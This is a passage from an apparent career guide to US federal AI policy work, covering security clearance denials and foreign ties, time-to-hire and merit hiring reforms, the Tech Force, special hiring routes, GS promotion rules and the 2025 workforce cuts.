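Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. These are the problems that applicants from the AI field probably need to think about most:

| Issue | What makes it worse | What can mitigate it |
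|---|---|---|
| Foreign contacts | Close relatives, property or business interests in a country that targets US secrets | Infrequent contact, a low-risk country, strong and long-standing ties to the United States |
| Drug use | Recent use, use while holding a clearance, or a plan to continue | Time since the last use, and a credible commitment to stop |
| Debts | Unpaid taxes or loans with no plan to deal with them | A cause such as illness or redundancy, and a record of repayments |
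| False answers | A deliberate omission that investigators discover | A prompt correction before anyone confronts the applicant |

Few people whose cases reach a decision are denied a clearance. The director of the Pentagon's hearings office told the advisory committee that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, found that the Defense Department's main adjudication office recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021, or 0.22 per cent. Those cases include some that were not clearance applications, so the rate is not an applicant's chance of denial.

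Intelligence agencies may be stricter. In fiscal year 2015, the last year for which the government published rates by named agency, the CIA denied 8.5 per cent of initial cases and the NSA 6.1 per cent. The State Department denied 0.1 per cent, but it could reject people at an earlier suitability review without counting them as clearance denials. All these rates leave out people who withdrew, took another job while they waited or never applied because they expected to fail.

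Financial problems cause more clearance denials than any other issue. Jones cites a Defense Department letter about 486 contractor denials in 2017, of which 378 involved finances, 102 personal conduct, 66 drug use and 33 foreign influence, with some involving several issues. These cases are old and cover only one group of contractors, but ClearanceJobs reported the same pattern in 627 more recent appeals, where finances outnumbered all other issues combined. It also reported that drug denials usually resulted from applicants not disclosing past use or saying they intended to continue, often with marijuana that was legal in their state.

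Lying on the form is therefore a bad idea even from a selfish point of view. If a graduate student discloses that he smoked marijuana three years ago, the concern fades with time. If he hides it and a former housemate tells an investigator, his honesty is also in question, and he may face criminal charges because false statements on the form are a federal offence. People also worry too much about therapy. According to Jones, the same Defense office took about 2.36 million actions between 2012 and 2018, and only 12 ended in denial or revocation for psychological reasons alone.

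Applicants can contest a proposed denial. The hearings office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons over a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong, so an applicant who receives one has reason to read it carefully before giving up. Adjudicators can sometimes grant eligibility on conditions, such as keeping to a repayment plan. They can do this for concerns about finances, drugs, alcohol, sexual behaviour and criminal conduct, but not foreign influence.

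### Foreign ties in an international field

Research on AI safety and governance is unusually international. An American in the field may have studied at Oxford, written papers with a Chinese co-author and married someone on a work visa. None of this disqualifies an applicant for a clearance by itself, and neither does dual citizenship. But applicants have to report close and continuing foreign contacts, and investigators need time to assess them.

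The concern raised by a foreign contact depends heavily on the country and the relationship. A British former colleague only has to be listed on the form, but the Chinese government could put pressure on even a loyal applicant through a parent in Beijing whom the applicant supports financially. Naturalised citizens are eligible for clearances at every level, but they are more likely to have close relatives abroad, so some will spend years becoming citizens and then face the slowest kind of clearance case.

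Foreign influence alone can be enough to deny a clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, Harvey (2026) denied one solely on that ground in July 2026, more than 18 months after the person applied. In Harvey's *ISCR Case No. 25-01240* (2026), finances and personal conduct also counted against the applicant. Such cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, because applicants without serious problems do not reach a judge. In the 2017 figures, foreign influence appeared in about 7 per cent of denials.

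For most people with ordinary foreign friendships, a clearance is more likely to be delayed than denied. It helps to start recording foreign addresses, trips and contacts now, because reconstructing seven years of conference travel from old emails is slow and error-prone. Most people would be worse off if they cut ties with foreign colleagues to improve their chances, since those relationships are often part of what makes them useful in policy work.

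The rules probably also limit the expertise inside government. Foreign students earn a large share of American doctorates in computer science, and the people who know most about Chinese AI laboratories often have family or professional connections in China. The restrictions protect real secrets, but they tend to keep some of this expertise in universities and think tanks, so officials have to seek it there.

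### Which AI policy posts need a clearance

*The US AI policy landscape* says that most White House roles require a clearance, as do many agency roles in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Each post has its own requirement, so the vacancy notice is the final authority, but the usual pattern is roughly as follows.

| Where | Clearance |
|---|---|
| National Security Council, NSA, CIA | Top Secret with compartmented access |
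| Other White House offices that work on AI | Usually some level |
| Defense and State | Often Secret or Top Secret |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Common for work that uses intelligence |
| Energy's national laboratories | L or Q for weapons and other classified work, none for much open research |
| CAISI | Depends on the post, since its official evaluation role is unclassified |
| Armed Services and Intelligence committees | Usually Top Secret, often with compartmented access |
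| Most staff in members' personal offices | None |
| State governments and most think tanks | None |

A federal job without a clearance can still involve a background check. Under the new system, a moderate-risk "public trust" post, which gives no access to classified information, requires the same tier of investigation as a Secret clearance. An employee who works on consumer protection cases against AI companies may therefore have to fill in a long questionnaire and wait weeks for the results.

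Evaluators will need a high-level clearance to work on the NSA's classified tests of frontier models, but someone can help write a major AI bill for the Senate Commerce Committee without seeing a classified document.

### Whether a clearance is career capital

Advisers and recruiters often describe a clearance as valuable career capital, something that makes later jobs and influence easier to obtain. The best evidence is the Performance Accountability Council's figure of about two days, on average, to transfer an existing clearance within the Defense Department. A candidate for a job there who already has a clearance may be able to read the files this week, while an equally good candidate without one may have to wait eight months. That difference could easily decide who gets hired, especially in a crisis.

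Transfers between other departments are harder to judge because the council doesn't yet publish comparable figures for them, and GAO has found the government's data on them unreliable. The new employer may also require a higher clearance level, a polygraph or its own suitability review. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also block a move, as contractors complained to DCSA.

People lose access to classified information when they leave a job that needs it. They may remain eligible for a while, but after a long enough absence they have to start the clearance process again. People who have had access to compartmented information must submit any writing that might touch on it for government review, even after they leave, which is awkward for anyone who wants to return to research or public advocacy.

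Recruitment sites have a commercial interest in making clearances sound valuable, and good studies of their effect on pay or promotion in AI policy are hard to find. Having a clearance certainly removes a delay. But a person who takes an unrelated contractor job just to get one spends two years to save about eight months, and might have been able to start the job they wanted on a preliminary determination anyway. If the contractor job is worth doing for its own sake, the clearance is a useful extra. Otherwise, an aspiring AI policy specialist would probably learn more from two years in a congressional office or think tank.

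## Time-to-hire and the reform of federal hiring

Clearances delay only some federal jobs, but almost every applicant has to go through the hiring process. The standard measure of its speed is time-to-hire, the number of days an agency takes to fill a job. The government-wide average was 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and the Trump administration wants to cut it to 80, mainly by using better tests of applicants and shared lists of candidates. The US Tech Force, a programme that recruits engineers, has been an early trial of both.

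### One vacancy from request to first day

Suppose an office in the Commerce Department wants a GS-9 analyst for a new team on AI chip exports. OPM's model timetable for an ordinary competitive hire adds up to 80 days. The table below groups its steps.

| Stage | What happens | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager confirms the need, and the human resources (HR) office checks the job description and plans how to test applicants | 8 |
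| Announcement | The agency writes a notice, posts it on the USAJOBS website and takes applications | 12 |
| Screening and assessment | HR removes people who are ineligible or unqualified and scores the rest | 15 |
| Certificate | HR sends the manager a list of the best candidates | 1 |
| Selection | The manager holds interviews, checks references and chooses | 15 |
| Tentative offer | The candidate accepts, subject to vetting | 3 |
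| Vetting | The agency makes its initial background checks | 10 |
| Firm offer and start | The candidate accepts, leaves her old job and reports for work | 16 |

The first stage depends on a job analysis, which lists the post's tasks and the skills they require. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency can reuse an old analysis if the job has hardly changed, but it should write a new one for a post unlike any other it has. Many AI policy posts are new, so they probably take longer than average at this stage. Since October 2025, managers have also had to wait for their agency's strategic hiring committee to approve every vacancy the agency creates or fills. The committees exist to control the size of the workforce.

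HR staff then screen the applicants, often without knowing much about the subject. They first check whether each applicant may legally hold the post, then whether the person has the education or experience for it. The manager who wanted an expert on chips may see no applications until the certificate arrives.

There are no good public figures on how many days agencies lose at each stage. The nearest evidence is a survey in the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The council's members are the chief human capital officers who run hiring at the large agencies. They said HR offices have too few resources to meet demand, which was one of the three barriers they named most often. They also called the process slow and too complex, and blamed laws and outdated procedures. These officials have an interest in larger HR budgets, and only about two-thirds of the council answered any part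 of the survey. But understaffing would explain why a stage that needs a few hours of work can last two weeks.

A bad certificate causes the longest delay. If the manager interviews the people on the list and wants none of them, the agency may have to announce the job again. The steps from announcement to selection take 43 days even in the model timetable, so one failed attempt turns an 80-day hire into a 123-day one.

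### What the 101 days measure

OPM collects time-to-hire figures each year from 24 large agencies. According to OPM's *Time-to-Hire data*, the count starts when a manager confirms the need for a hire. Agencies report one average up to the day the candidate accepts a tentative offer and another up to the first day at work. The 101-day figure is almost certainly the second. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) also ends the count on the first day at work but starts it when an applicant expresses interest, which does not fit OPM's definition. If OPM's definition is right, an applicant waits about ten days less than the official figure, because the count starts before the job appears on USAJOBS.

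However, the average covers only searches that ended in a hire. It leaves out jobs that agencies advertised but never filled, and the months a person spent on unsuccessful applications before the one that worked. It also leaves out time spent waiting for jobs to open, such as a policy graduate's wait during the freeze on most civilian hiring from January to October 2025.

OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) set a time-to-hire target of 80 days for both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026), published the same month, lists the 80-day target only for 2027 and sets an easier one for 2026, an average of three hires per job announcement. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and a government-wide result is hard to find. OPM still described 80 days as the aim in August, when it issued a memo on the use of AI in hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's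 *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*. OPM's public dashboard on hiring speed covers only the occupations that the government considers critical to agencies' missions.

When a new average appears, it will deserve some caution, since OPM concedes in its performance plan that it lacks complete and reliable government-wide data on hiring. *Time to Hire* (2026), a report by GAO's inspector general, found that hiring for GAO's most important occupations took about 103 days on average in fiscal 2024. It also found that GAO's internal figures had left out about 30 per cent of those hires and used inaccurate start dates for the rest. As an audit office, GAO is probably more careful with data than most agencies.

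The history also gives reason for doubt. In October 2010 agencies missed the government-wide hiring goal by about 20 days, according to Federal News Network's *OPM plan cuts hiring time* (2010). In fiscal 2024 they missed the 80-day goal by 21 days. The earlier reforms did work at first. Federal News Network's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* describes a fall from roughly 180 days to just over 100 in a single year, when the goal was already 80. So agencies can cut the worst delays quickly, but they have not yet cut the last 20 days government-wide. Until OPM publishes a better figure, 101 days is a sensible assumption for career planning.

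### From self-ratings to tests

For years many HR offices scored applicants mainly by questionnaire. Applicants rated their own skill at each task, often from one to five, and the agency ranked them by their answers. This method rewards confidence and exaggeration. Suppose a notice asks about experience evaluating AI models. One applicant has tested language models for two years but gives herself a four because she knows people who are better at it. Another has only read some articles about it and gives himself a five. He scores higher, and if enough other applicants overrate themselves too, she doesn't make the certificate.

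Questionnaires that ask applicants to rate themselves also waste time. When most of the people on a list have overrated themselves, the manager has to find this out in interviews and may then reject the whole list. Better tests could therefore speed up hiring overall, even though they take longer to run than a questionnaire.

The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, required OPM to plan a move from self-ratings to technical assessments in the competitive service. Under the act, an assessment must relate to the particular job, be based on a job analysis and let applicants demonstrate their skills, and it cannot rely mainly on an automated self-rating. For the AI evaluation job, an agency might ask applicants to find the flaws in a short safety report, or have two specialists interview everyone with the same questions and scoring guide.

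The administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 made the change mandatory. Agencies may now use self-ratings only to check minimum qualifications, unless OPM permits otherwise, and every competitive hire must include at least one technical or alternative assessment. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* also lists a two-page limit on résumés. Applicants face the four essay questions as well, which federal workers have challenged in court as a loyalty test.

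The plan also changes which applicants reach the manager. Under the "rule of many", in force since a final rule of September 2025, an agency sets a passing score or takes a fixed number or share of the applicants. If 150 people take a test for the chip job, the agency could send the manager the top 20. Before that, agencies sorted people into broad groups such as "qualified" and "best qualified", and managers chose from the highest group. Eligible veterans keep their legal preference under both systems.

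According to OPM, about 20 per cent of positions were filled using competency-based assessments in fiscal 2024. Its targets are 75 per cent for 2026 and 100 per cent for 2027, but there are no published results to compare with them. OPM expected to issue its first report on agencies' compliance by the end of September 2026, and listed resistance to giving up self-ratings as a risk. OPM also has less capacity to press agencies to change. A GAO review covered by HR Dive found that staff departures had reduced institutional knowledge at OPM.

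An agency could comply and still choose badly, because a generic online test of reasoning counts as an assessment. Such a test may help to find capable generalists, but it can't show whether someone understands chip supply chains. Tests written by specialists are more informative but take more of the specialists' time. OPM hopes to spread that work across several jobs with standard assessments whose results can be reused. OPM's director argues in *Trust but verify* that this "portability" will save applicants from repeating the process for each vacancy. It would help most in common jobs such as program analysis. A small office that needs one expert on AI-enabled biological risk will probably have to write its own test.

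AI tools may also save some days. OPM's August 2026 memo encourages agencies to use them for drafting job notices and reviewing résumés, as long as an official independently checks the underlying material. These uses would speed up the announcement and screening stages but do little to shorten vetting.

### Whether dropping degree rules changes who gets hired

Along with introducing the new tests, OPM has been removing degree requirements. By March 2026 it had reviewed 70 per cent of the occupational classifications that required a degree, and it planned to justify or change the rest during the fiscal year. Both parties have generally supported the idea because degree requirements shut out people who could do the work.

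Removing degree requirements may not change much by itself, though. The best-known evidence comes from private employers. A 2024 study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, found that dropping degree requirements had affected fewer than one in 700 hires the previous year. Many firms changed their advertisements but kept hiring the same kinds of people. The effect could be larger in federal agencies because they have to follow formal scoring rules. Comparable results for federal jobs are not yet available, and the rule for information technology posts changed only in April 2026.

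The effect of dropping degree requirements depends on what agencies use instead. If a test decides who reaches the certificate, a self-taught programmer can outscore a graduate and get an interview. If HR staff only read résumés, they may still treat a famous university as a sign of ability. Either way, the change does little for aspiring policy analysts, because most of their posts already had no formal degree requirement.

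### Shared certificates

A law signed in 2016 lets agencies filling similar posts share a certificate, which is a list of vetted candidates. One agency, or OPM, advertises the job and screens and tests the applicants, and other agencies can then hire from the list without a new announcement. The stages before selection take 36 days in the model timetable. A second agency still has to confirm that it needs someone, but it could save about a month.

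The Biden administration also promoted shared certificates, according to Nextgov's *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026). OPM director Kupor wants to go further. He complained that applicants whom one agency turns down may never hear about jobs elsewhere that they are well qualified for, and said that in a perfect world the government would send people suitable openings.

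Guidance from July 2026 turned this into numbers. MeriTalk reports that agencies' plans for fiscal 2027 have to address these targets:

- At least 33 per cent of new external hires should be early-career workers, including recent graduates and interns.
- At least 60 per cent of external hires in the competitive service should come from shared certificates.
- Every external hire should pass a validated technical assessment or an alternative that OPM has approved.

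Agencies had to submit their plans by the end of September 2026 and now report progress each quarter. If they come close to the second target, a person who applies only to notices from three favourite offices will miss a large share of the openings. It makes sense to apply to pooled announcements for analysts as well, and to let other agencies see the application where the form offers this. The early-career target should help people in their twenties, at least in agencies that are growing. Kupor told WTOP News (*OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year*, 2026) that workers with five to seven years' experience make up 7 per cent of the federal workforce, compared with 22 per cent in the rest of the economy.

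The same guidance encourages agencies to put new technology jobs outside the Washington area. That could suit an engineer who wants to live in Ohio, but it would be less useful to someone who hopes to meet the people who write AI policy, most of whom work in Washington.

Vacancies are also up from a year ago. Job announcements on the government's main hiring site rose by 23 per cent in March 2026 compared with February, according to The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again*. The president's budget proposal for 2027 included net staff increases at Commerce and Defense, two of the main departments for AI policy. One month's rise is weak evidence of a trend, though, and the proposed staff increases depend on Congress's approval.

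### The US Tech Force as a test case

OPM gave shared certificates its full attention in the Tech Force, a programme that began in December 2025 with the goal of bringing about 1,000 engineers into government for two years each. OPM ran one central application process, and candidates had to pass a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview before agencies saw them (Federal News Network, 2026). The first two lists of candidates came out in March 2026.

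| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Programme announced |
| March 2026 | First two lists, with 353 software engineers and 201 data specialists |
| April 2026 | Third list of 163 people, which brings the total to just over 700 |
| May 2026 | About 200 people hired, of whom 10 have started work |
| June 2026 | About 60 people at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 people at work |

The figures for candidates come from FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, and those for people at work come from its *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

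OPM had hundreds of tested candidates within four months of starting a new programme, but the delay came afterwards. In May only one in twenty of the people agencies had hired was at work, and the first had started about five months after the launch. Kupor acknowledged in April that HR takes time to produce an offer after an agency has chosen a candidate. Shared certificates don't shorten onboarding, the paperwork and checks between an offer and the first day. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that bringing in good candidates did not solve the problem of lengthy onboarding.

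Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, offered a more contentious explanation in an August post, writing that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post. His complaint is one manager's experience, and Congress created the preference deliberately, so lawmakers may accept slower hiring or a narrower choice of candidates in some cases.

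Hiring has since sped up. From June to mid-November the programme added about 440 people, or nearly 90 a month. At that rate it would reach 1,000 around May 2027, about 17 months after its launch. Kupor said in November that it was "going really well", and OPM insists that it will meet the goal. Five hundred engineers in a year is a lot for the federal government, but it is half of what the administration promised for the first group.

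The two-year terms have critics too. Kupor told a House subcommittee that young people think in small increments rather than 40-year careers, according to FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work*. Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat, replied that the administration had badly undermined the stability of government work. Former federal technologists have questioned whether people so early in their careers are qualified enough, and others doubt that the programme's effects will last once its members leave.

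For a career in AI policy, the Tech Force is at best an indirect route. It recruits software engineers, data scientists, product managers and, more recently, cybersecurity specialists, most of whom will build and repair the government's own systems. An engineer at Treasury might get to know the officials who write financial rules for AI, and would leave with federal experience that counts towards a higher grade, but she would not have been hired to write those rules. Like Tech Force recruits, policy applicants should expect a long gap between "yes" and their first day, because their paperwork goes through similar HR offices.

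### Ways around the ordinary process

Agencies can use several special authorities to skip parts of the ordinary hiring process. Many fellowships that bring outsiders into agencies rely on one of them.

#### Direct-hire authority

An agency with direct-hire authority can skip veterans' preference and the rating and ranking of applicants. OPM grants this authority where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need for them. The agency must still give public notice of the job, and the July 2026 guidance calls for an assessment. If the office in Commerce had the authority and met a suitable chip engineer at a conference in March, it could point her to an open notice and make her an offer without first scoring 150 other people. An agency can show a shortage of machine learning engineers much more easily than a shortage of policy analysts. But OPM has in the past extended the authority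 to some program analysts who work on AI, so it's worth checking the notice.

#### Excepted appointments

Agencies set most of their own procedures for excepted posts. A general counsel's office can interview a lawyer it already knows and appoint him within weeks if his background raises no problems. At the NSA the same freedom saves much less time, because every new employee needs a high-level clearance. Someone in an excepted post may later have to compete as an outside applicant for a job in the competitive service.

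#### Temporary loans

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofit organisations lend staff to federal agencies. A loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. The person usually remains an employee of the home institution, and the two organisations agree on how to divide the salary. Because the agency is not filling a permanent federal job, it does not have to hold a competition.

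This is probably the best route for an established researcher who wants to work in government for a while without giving up a career elsewhere. A professor who studies AI evaluations could spend two years at CAISI and then return to her university. AI companies can't lend staff under the act because it doesn't cover businesses. Recent graduates can't easily use it either, since they first need a permanent job at an eligible institution and an agency that specifically wants them. People on loan have to follow federal conflict-of-interest rules, which may keep them out of decisions that affect their home institution.

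#### Higher pay

None of these routes solves the salary problem. In the survey of human capital officers, 76 per cent named uncompetitive pay among the top three barriers to hiring digital talent, a category that includes AI specialists. The next most common answer was weak recruitment, at 36 per cent. General Schedule salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year, well below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers.

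In 2026 Trump ordered the use of a special pay authority for up to 400 national security roles, and OPM issued the final rule in August, as Sandiford reported for Federal News Network. This could matter for a few senior people, such as an experienced evaluator whom the NSA wants to lead tests of frontier models. But 400 posts is about one in 5,000 federal civilian jobs, and agencies will want many of them for fields other than AI, so a new analyst has no reason to expect one. Higher pay won't speed up a background investigation either, although it may persuade a good candidate to wait for the result.

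### The total wait

The hiring and clearance averages can be combined in an example. Suppose a manager in Washington confirms the need for a GS-9 AI policy analyst on 4 January 2027, and the agency posts the job notice ten days later. An ordinary hire takes the agency 101 days, 21 more than the model timetable. If all of that delay comes before the tentative offer, the agency makes the offer on 20 March. If the post needs a Top Secret clearance, the clearance process replaces the ten days that the timetable allows for vetting.

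| Situation | First day at work | Days since the notice appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No clearance, 80-day target met | 25 March 2027 | 70 |
| No clearance, 101-day average | 15 April 2027 | 91 |
| Top Secret, start allowed on a preliminary determination | 15 April 2027, with full access from 18 November | 91 |
| Top Secret required first, at the government-wide average of 148 days | 31 August 2027 | 229 |
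| Top Secret required first, at the contractor average of 243 days | 4 December 2027 | 324 |

The last two rows slightly overstate the wait because the 101-day average already includes some people who needed a clearance. They also leave out any delay from complications with the clearance.

The hiring reforms would noticeably help the uncleared analyst. If the agency met the 80-day target, she would start three weeks earlier, after 70 days instead of 91. The person who needs a Top Secret clearance would also save three weeks, but from a wait of almost eleven months if his clearance took the contractor average. Permission to start on a preliminary determination would help him most, bringing his first day forward by more than seven months. He should ask about this before he accepts the tentative offer, and keep his current job until the firm offer arrives.

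Both of them got the first job they applied for. In the model timetable, the manager chooses a candidate about 40 days after the job notice appears, so a person who applies for one job at a time and succeeds on the fourth attempt loses roughly another four months. Applying for all four at once would avoid most of that delay.

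## Promotion and the years to a senior post

A policy analyst who starts at GS-9 in April 2027 needs five promotions to reach GS-15, the grade at which she might run a division that drafts export rules. Until October 2026, federal rules required at least five years for these promotions. They usually take much longer, because above the middle grades she needs a vacancy and a manager who picks her for it. Political appointees skip the grades, but most of those who have recently held senior AI posts had worked for well over a decade first.

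### The fastest possible climb

Analysts normally skip GS-8 and GS-10, so they move from GS-7 through GS-9, 11, 12, 13 and 14 to GS-15. My Federal Retirement, an advice site for federal workers, lists one year between promotions from GS-7 to GS-13 under the old 52-week time-in-grade rule. The six promotions from GS-7 to GS-15 therefore took at least six years, and people who entered at a higher grade needed fewer promotions.

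| Entry grade | Promotions to GS-15 | Minimum years under the old rule | Earliest GS-15 after an April 2027 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-5 | 7 | 7 | 2034 |
| GS-7 | 6 | 6 | 2033 |
| GS-9 | 5 | 5 | 2032 |
| GS-11 | 4 | 4 | 2031 |
| GS-13 | 2 | 2 | 2029 |

Very few people keep to this timetable. The first promotions can come quickly because many analyst posts have a career ladder. An agency might advertise a job at GS-9 with promotion potential to GS-13, and the manager can then promote the analyst each year without a new competition. These promotions aren't automatic, and agencies can require a certain performance rating, evidence that the office has higher-level work, or confirmation that it has the money.

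To rise past the top of the ladder, the analyst has to compete for a vacancy. Suppose an office has eight analysts at GS-13, two at GS-14 and one division chief at GS-15. Even if all eight are excellent, most will have to wait for someone to leave or look for a job elsewhere. If our analyst reaches GS-13 in 2030, waits three years for a GS-14 post and then four for a GS-15 one, she becomes a division chief in 2037. These waits are assumptions, not averages, but they bring her total to ten years, twice the minimum of five.

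Good public figures on how long people actually take to get from GS-7 to GS-15 are hard to find, but ages give a rough idea. In recent workforce data, the average GS-15 employee was around 50 and the average career member of the Senior Executive Service (SES) was in the mid-fifties. Many of these people reached their posts years earlier or joined the government in mid-career. Still, someone who entered at 25 and was promoted as fast as possible would be a GS-15 at 31, almost twenty years younger than the average GS-15 employee.

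The SES has no fixed waiting period. Agencies usually look for people who have already managed staff and budgets at about GS-15 level, so technical ability alone is seldom enough. A review board run by OPM also has to certify most new career executives. An expert on model evaluations who has never supervised anyone may be better suited to the separate senior ranks for scientists and specialists, which offer comparable pay without the same management duties.

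### How a wartime rule lasted 76 years

Congress created the time-in-grade waiting period in 1950 through the Whitten Amendment. The Korean War had just begun, and Congress wanted to prevent the civil service from growing and its grades from multiplying as they had in the Second World War. According to OPM's (2026) proposal to end the waiting period, the amendment also made all promotions and appointments temporary, so that agencies could reverse them after the war, and required agencies to check every year that each post was in the right grade.

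The law expired in September 1978, but the waiting period survived because OPM's predecessor, the Civil Service Commission, had already written it into regulation. OPM proposed to abolish it in the 1990s and again in 2008. Government Executive's *OPM moves to allow agencies to promote workers faster* (2026) describes these as failed efforts of the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations.

The 2008 attempt to eliminate the time-in-grade requirement got as far as a final rule, which OPM (2008) issued that November after comments from seven agencies, five unions and dozens of individuals. Some critics expected managers to play favourites. Others, according to FedSmith's *Faster Promotions Coming for Some Federal Employees* (2008), warned of "grade creep", in which agencies promote people without giving them harder work and payroll costs rise. The rule was due to start in March 2009, but the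 new Obama administration postponed it twice and withdrew it in August. OPM's *Time-in-Grade Eliminated* (2009) justified the withdrawal by saying it would be better to consider pay, performance and staffing together than to change one rule at a time. OPM never finished that broader review.

The Trump administration revived the idea in May 2026 and published the final rule on 19 October. Final rules normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, so the earliest normal start date would be 18 November. Employees should check with their HR office before relying on the rule. Agencies may also have to rewrite their promotion plans, which OPM expected to take about 250 hours per agency.

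### What its abolition changes

In an article quoted by RedState, OPM director Scott Kupor defended the change with the example of a new employee who masters her job within six months. Her supervisor wants to promote her, but the time-in-grade rule prevents it. The example is misleading because the qualification standards still generally require a year of experience, and she has only six months. OPM pointed to the same requirement in 2008 to reassure critics.

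So a typical graduate who starts at GS-7 gains little, and six years is still roughly the minimum. People who enter below the level of their previous work benefit most. Suppose an engineer spends two years testing models at an AI company, doing work that an agency would accept as GS-12 level. She then takes a GS-9 job because it is the only opening. Under the old rule, she would have needed three internal promotions, and so three years, to reach GS-13. Now her agency can consider her for a GS-13 post as soon as one opens.

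Even before October, the rule didn't apply to employees who competed for another job through a public announcement, so she could have avoided it that way. It also didn't apply to the excepted service, unless an agency chose to impose it, or to movement within the broad pay bands that NIST uses. The October change therefore makes little difference to many lawyers, intelligence analysts and CAISI staff.

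OPM doesn't expect many very fast promotions. It says it knows of no widespread abuse in jobs that were already exempt, and it cites a pay-band experiment at China Lake, a Navy research centre in California, where employees at first advanced more slowly than people on the General Schedule. This evidence eases worries about grade creep, but it also makes it seem less likely that abolishing the waiting period will transform careers. Agencies may also keep a waiting period of their own.

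The remaining one-year experience requirement may not last. In March 2026 Kupor told House appropriators that he wanted to replace degree and tenure requirements with measures of performance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump HR Chief Wants to End Time, Education-Based Promotions* (2026). If OPM's new qualification standards drop the requirement, there will be no fixed minimum time to reach GS-15, and managers will have even more say over who is promoted.

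Managers already have a great deal of influence over promotion, because they decide who gets the experience that counts toward it. Tarquinii (2026), a former federal HR chief, argues in *OPM is ending a promotion rule* that managers should pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make employees competitive. Consider two GS-12 analysts in the same office. One leads the talks with Defense and State over a chip rule, while the other prepares the weekly summary. After a year both have served the same time, but only the first can show work close to GS-13 level. New analysts should ask for assignments like hers early, and consider moving if they never get one.

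### The political route

The president can use a political appointment to put a 35-year-old above officials who have spent 25 years in the department. In 2025 Trump added a category of political appointment through the White House's *Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service*. The category covers policy-making and policy-advocating posts whose holders normally change with the president.

The table below lists a small, hand-picked group of people who have recently held senior AI posts. The years are rounded and counted from the end of full-time study.

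| Official | Post and year of appointment | Years of work before it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI, 2023 | About 7, after a doctorate | Harvard and Georgetown, then other White House posts |
| Dean Ball | Senior policy adviser, OSTP, 2025 | About 11 | Think tanks and foundations |
| Michael Kratsios | Director, OSTP, 2025 | About 17 | Investment firms, the first Trump administration, Scale AI |
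| Sriram Krishnan | White House senior policy adviser on AI, 2025 | Nearly 20 | Technology companies and venture capital |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), 2024 | About 25 | NIST |
| Jay Clayton | Head of the Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | More than 30 | Law, financial regulation, federal prosecution |
| Alan Estevez | Head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022 | About 40 | Defense Department, then consulting |

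Only Tabassi and Estevez spent most of their working lives in the federal government before these posts, and they are among the three with the longest careers. Buchanan and Ball, who reached their posts fastest, became advisers rather than agency heads. Both had already written extensively about technology policy. Ball left after about four months, soon after the administration published an AI plan he had helped write.

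The table makes the political route look easier than it is, because it includes only people who got the jobs. Thousands of professors, investors and think tank researchers have worked on technology for ten or twenty years without being offered a White House appointment. An analyst who performs well in the civil service has a reasonable chance of reaching GS-13 or GS-14, but any particular outsider is far less likely to become a senior AI appointee, and has almost no chance while the other party holds the presidency. Someone who gets a political post in July 2027 will have only about 18 months before the next inauguration.

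### How secure the jobs are

#### The cuts of 2025

Civil servants used to accept slow promotion partly in return for job security. That bargain looked much weaker after about 300,000 people, roughly one in eight employees, left the federal workforce in 2025. Many took the deferred resignation programme, which gave them paid leave until an agreed departure date. OPM has since written this use of paid leave into its regulations (Federal News Network, *OPM cements rule allowing paid leave for ‘workforce realignment’ reasons*, 2026). The new rule also specifies when an agency can refuse to let someone withdraw a resignation (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026).

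Employees on probation, which usually covers the first year of a competitive job, had the least protection. In February 2025 agencies began dismissing probationary staff, eventually around 25,000 of them, including dozens at NIST. Some had years of federal service but had recently changed posts. Lower courts ordered agencies to reinstate many of them, but higher courts put the main orders on hold. Since April 2025, a new employee's job ends automatically when probation does, unless the agency certifies that keeping the person serves the public interest.

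The cuts can both speed up and slow down promotion in AI policy. When a senior official resigns, the vacancy may go to a GS-13 or GS-14 below. But the agency can abolish the post instead, and it now needs a committee's approval to fill it. An analyst in a growing team might rise unusually fast, while one in a shrinking department could lose both her mentor and the job she hoped to move into.

Other rules have since weakened protections across the workforce. OPM can now remove employees at any agency over suitability and conduct, with most avenues of appeal closed (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings*). Four more rules, reported a month later, together move several kinds of appeal from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is independent, to OPM, which will therefore judge some disputes over the personnel policy it sets (Wagner, 2026,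 *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

#### Schedule Policy/Career

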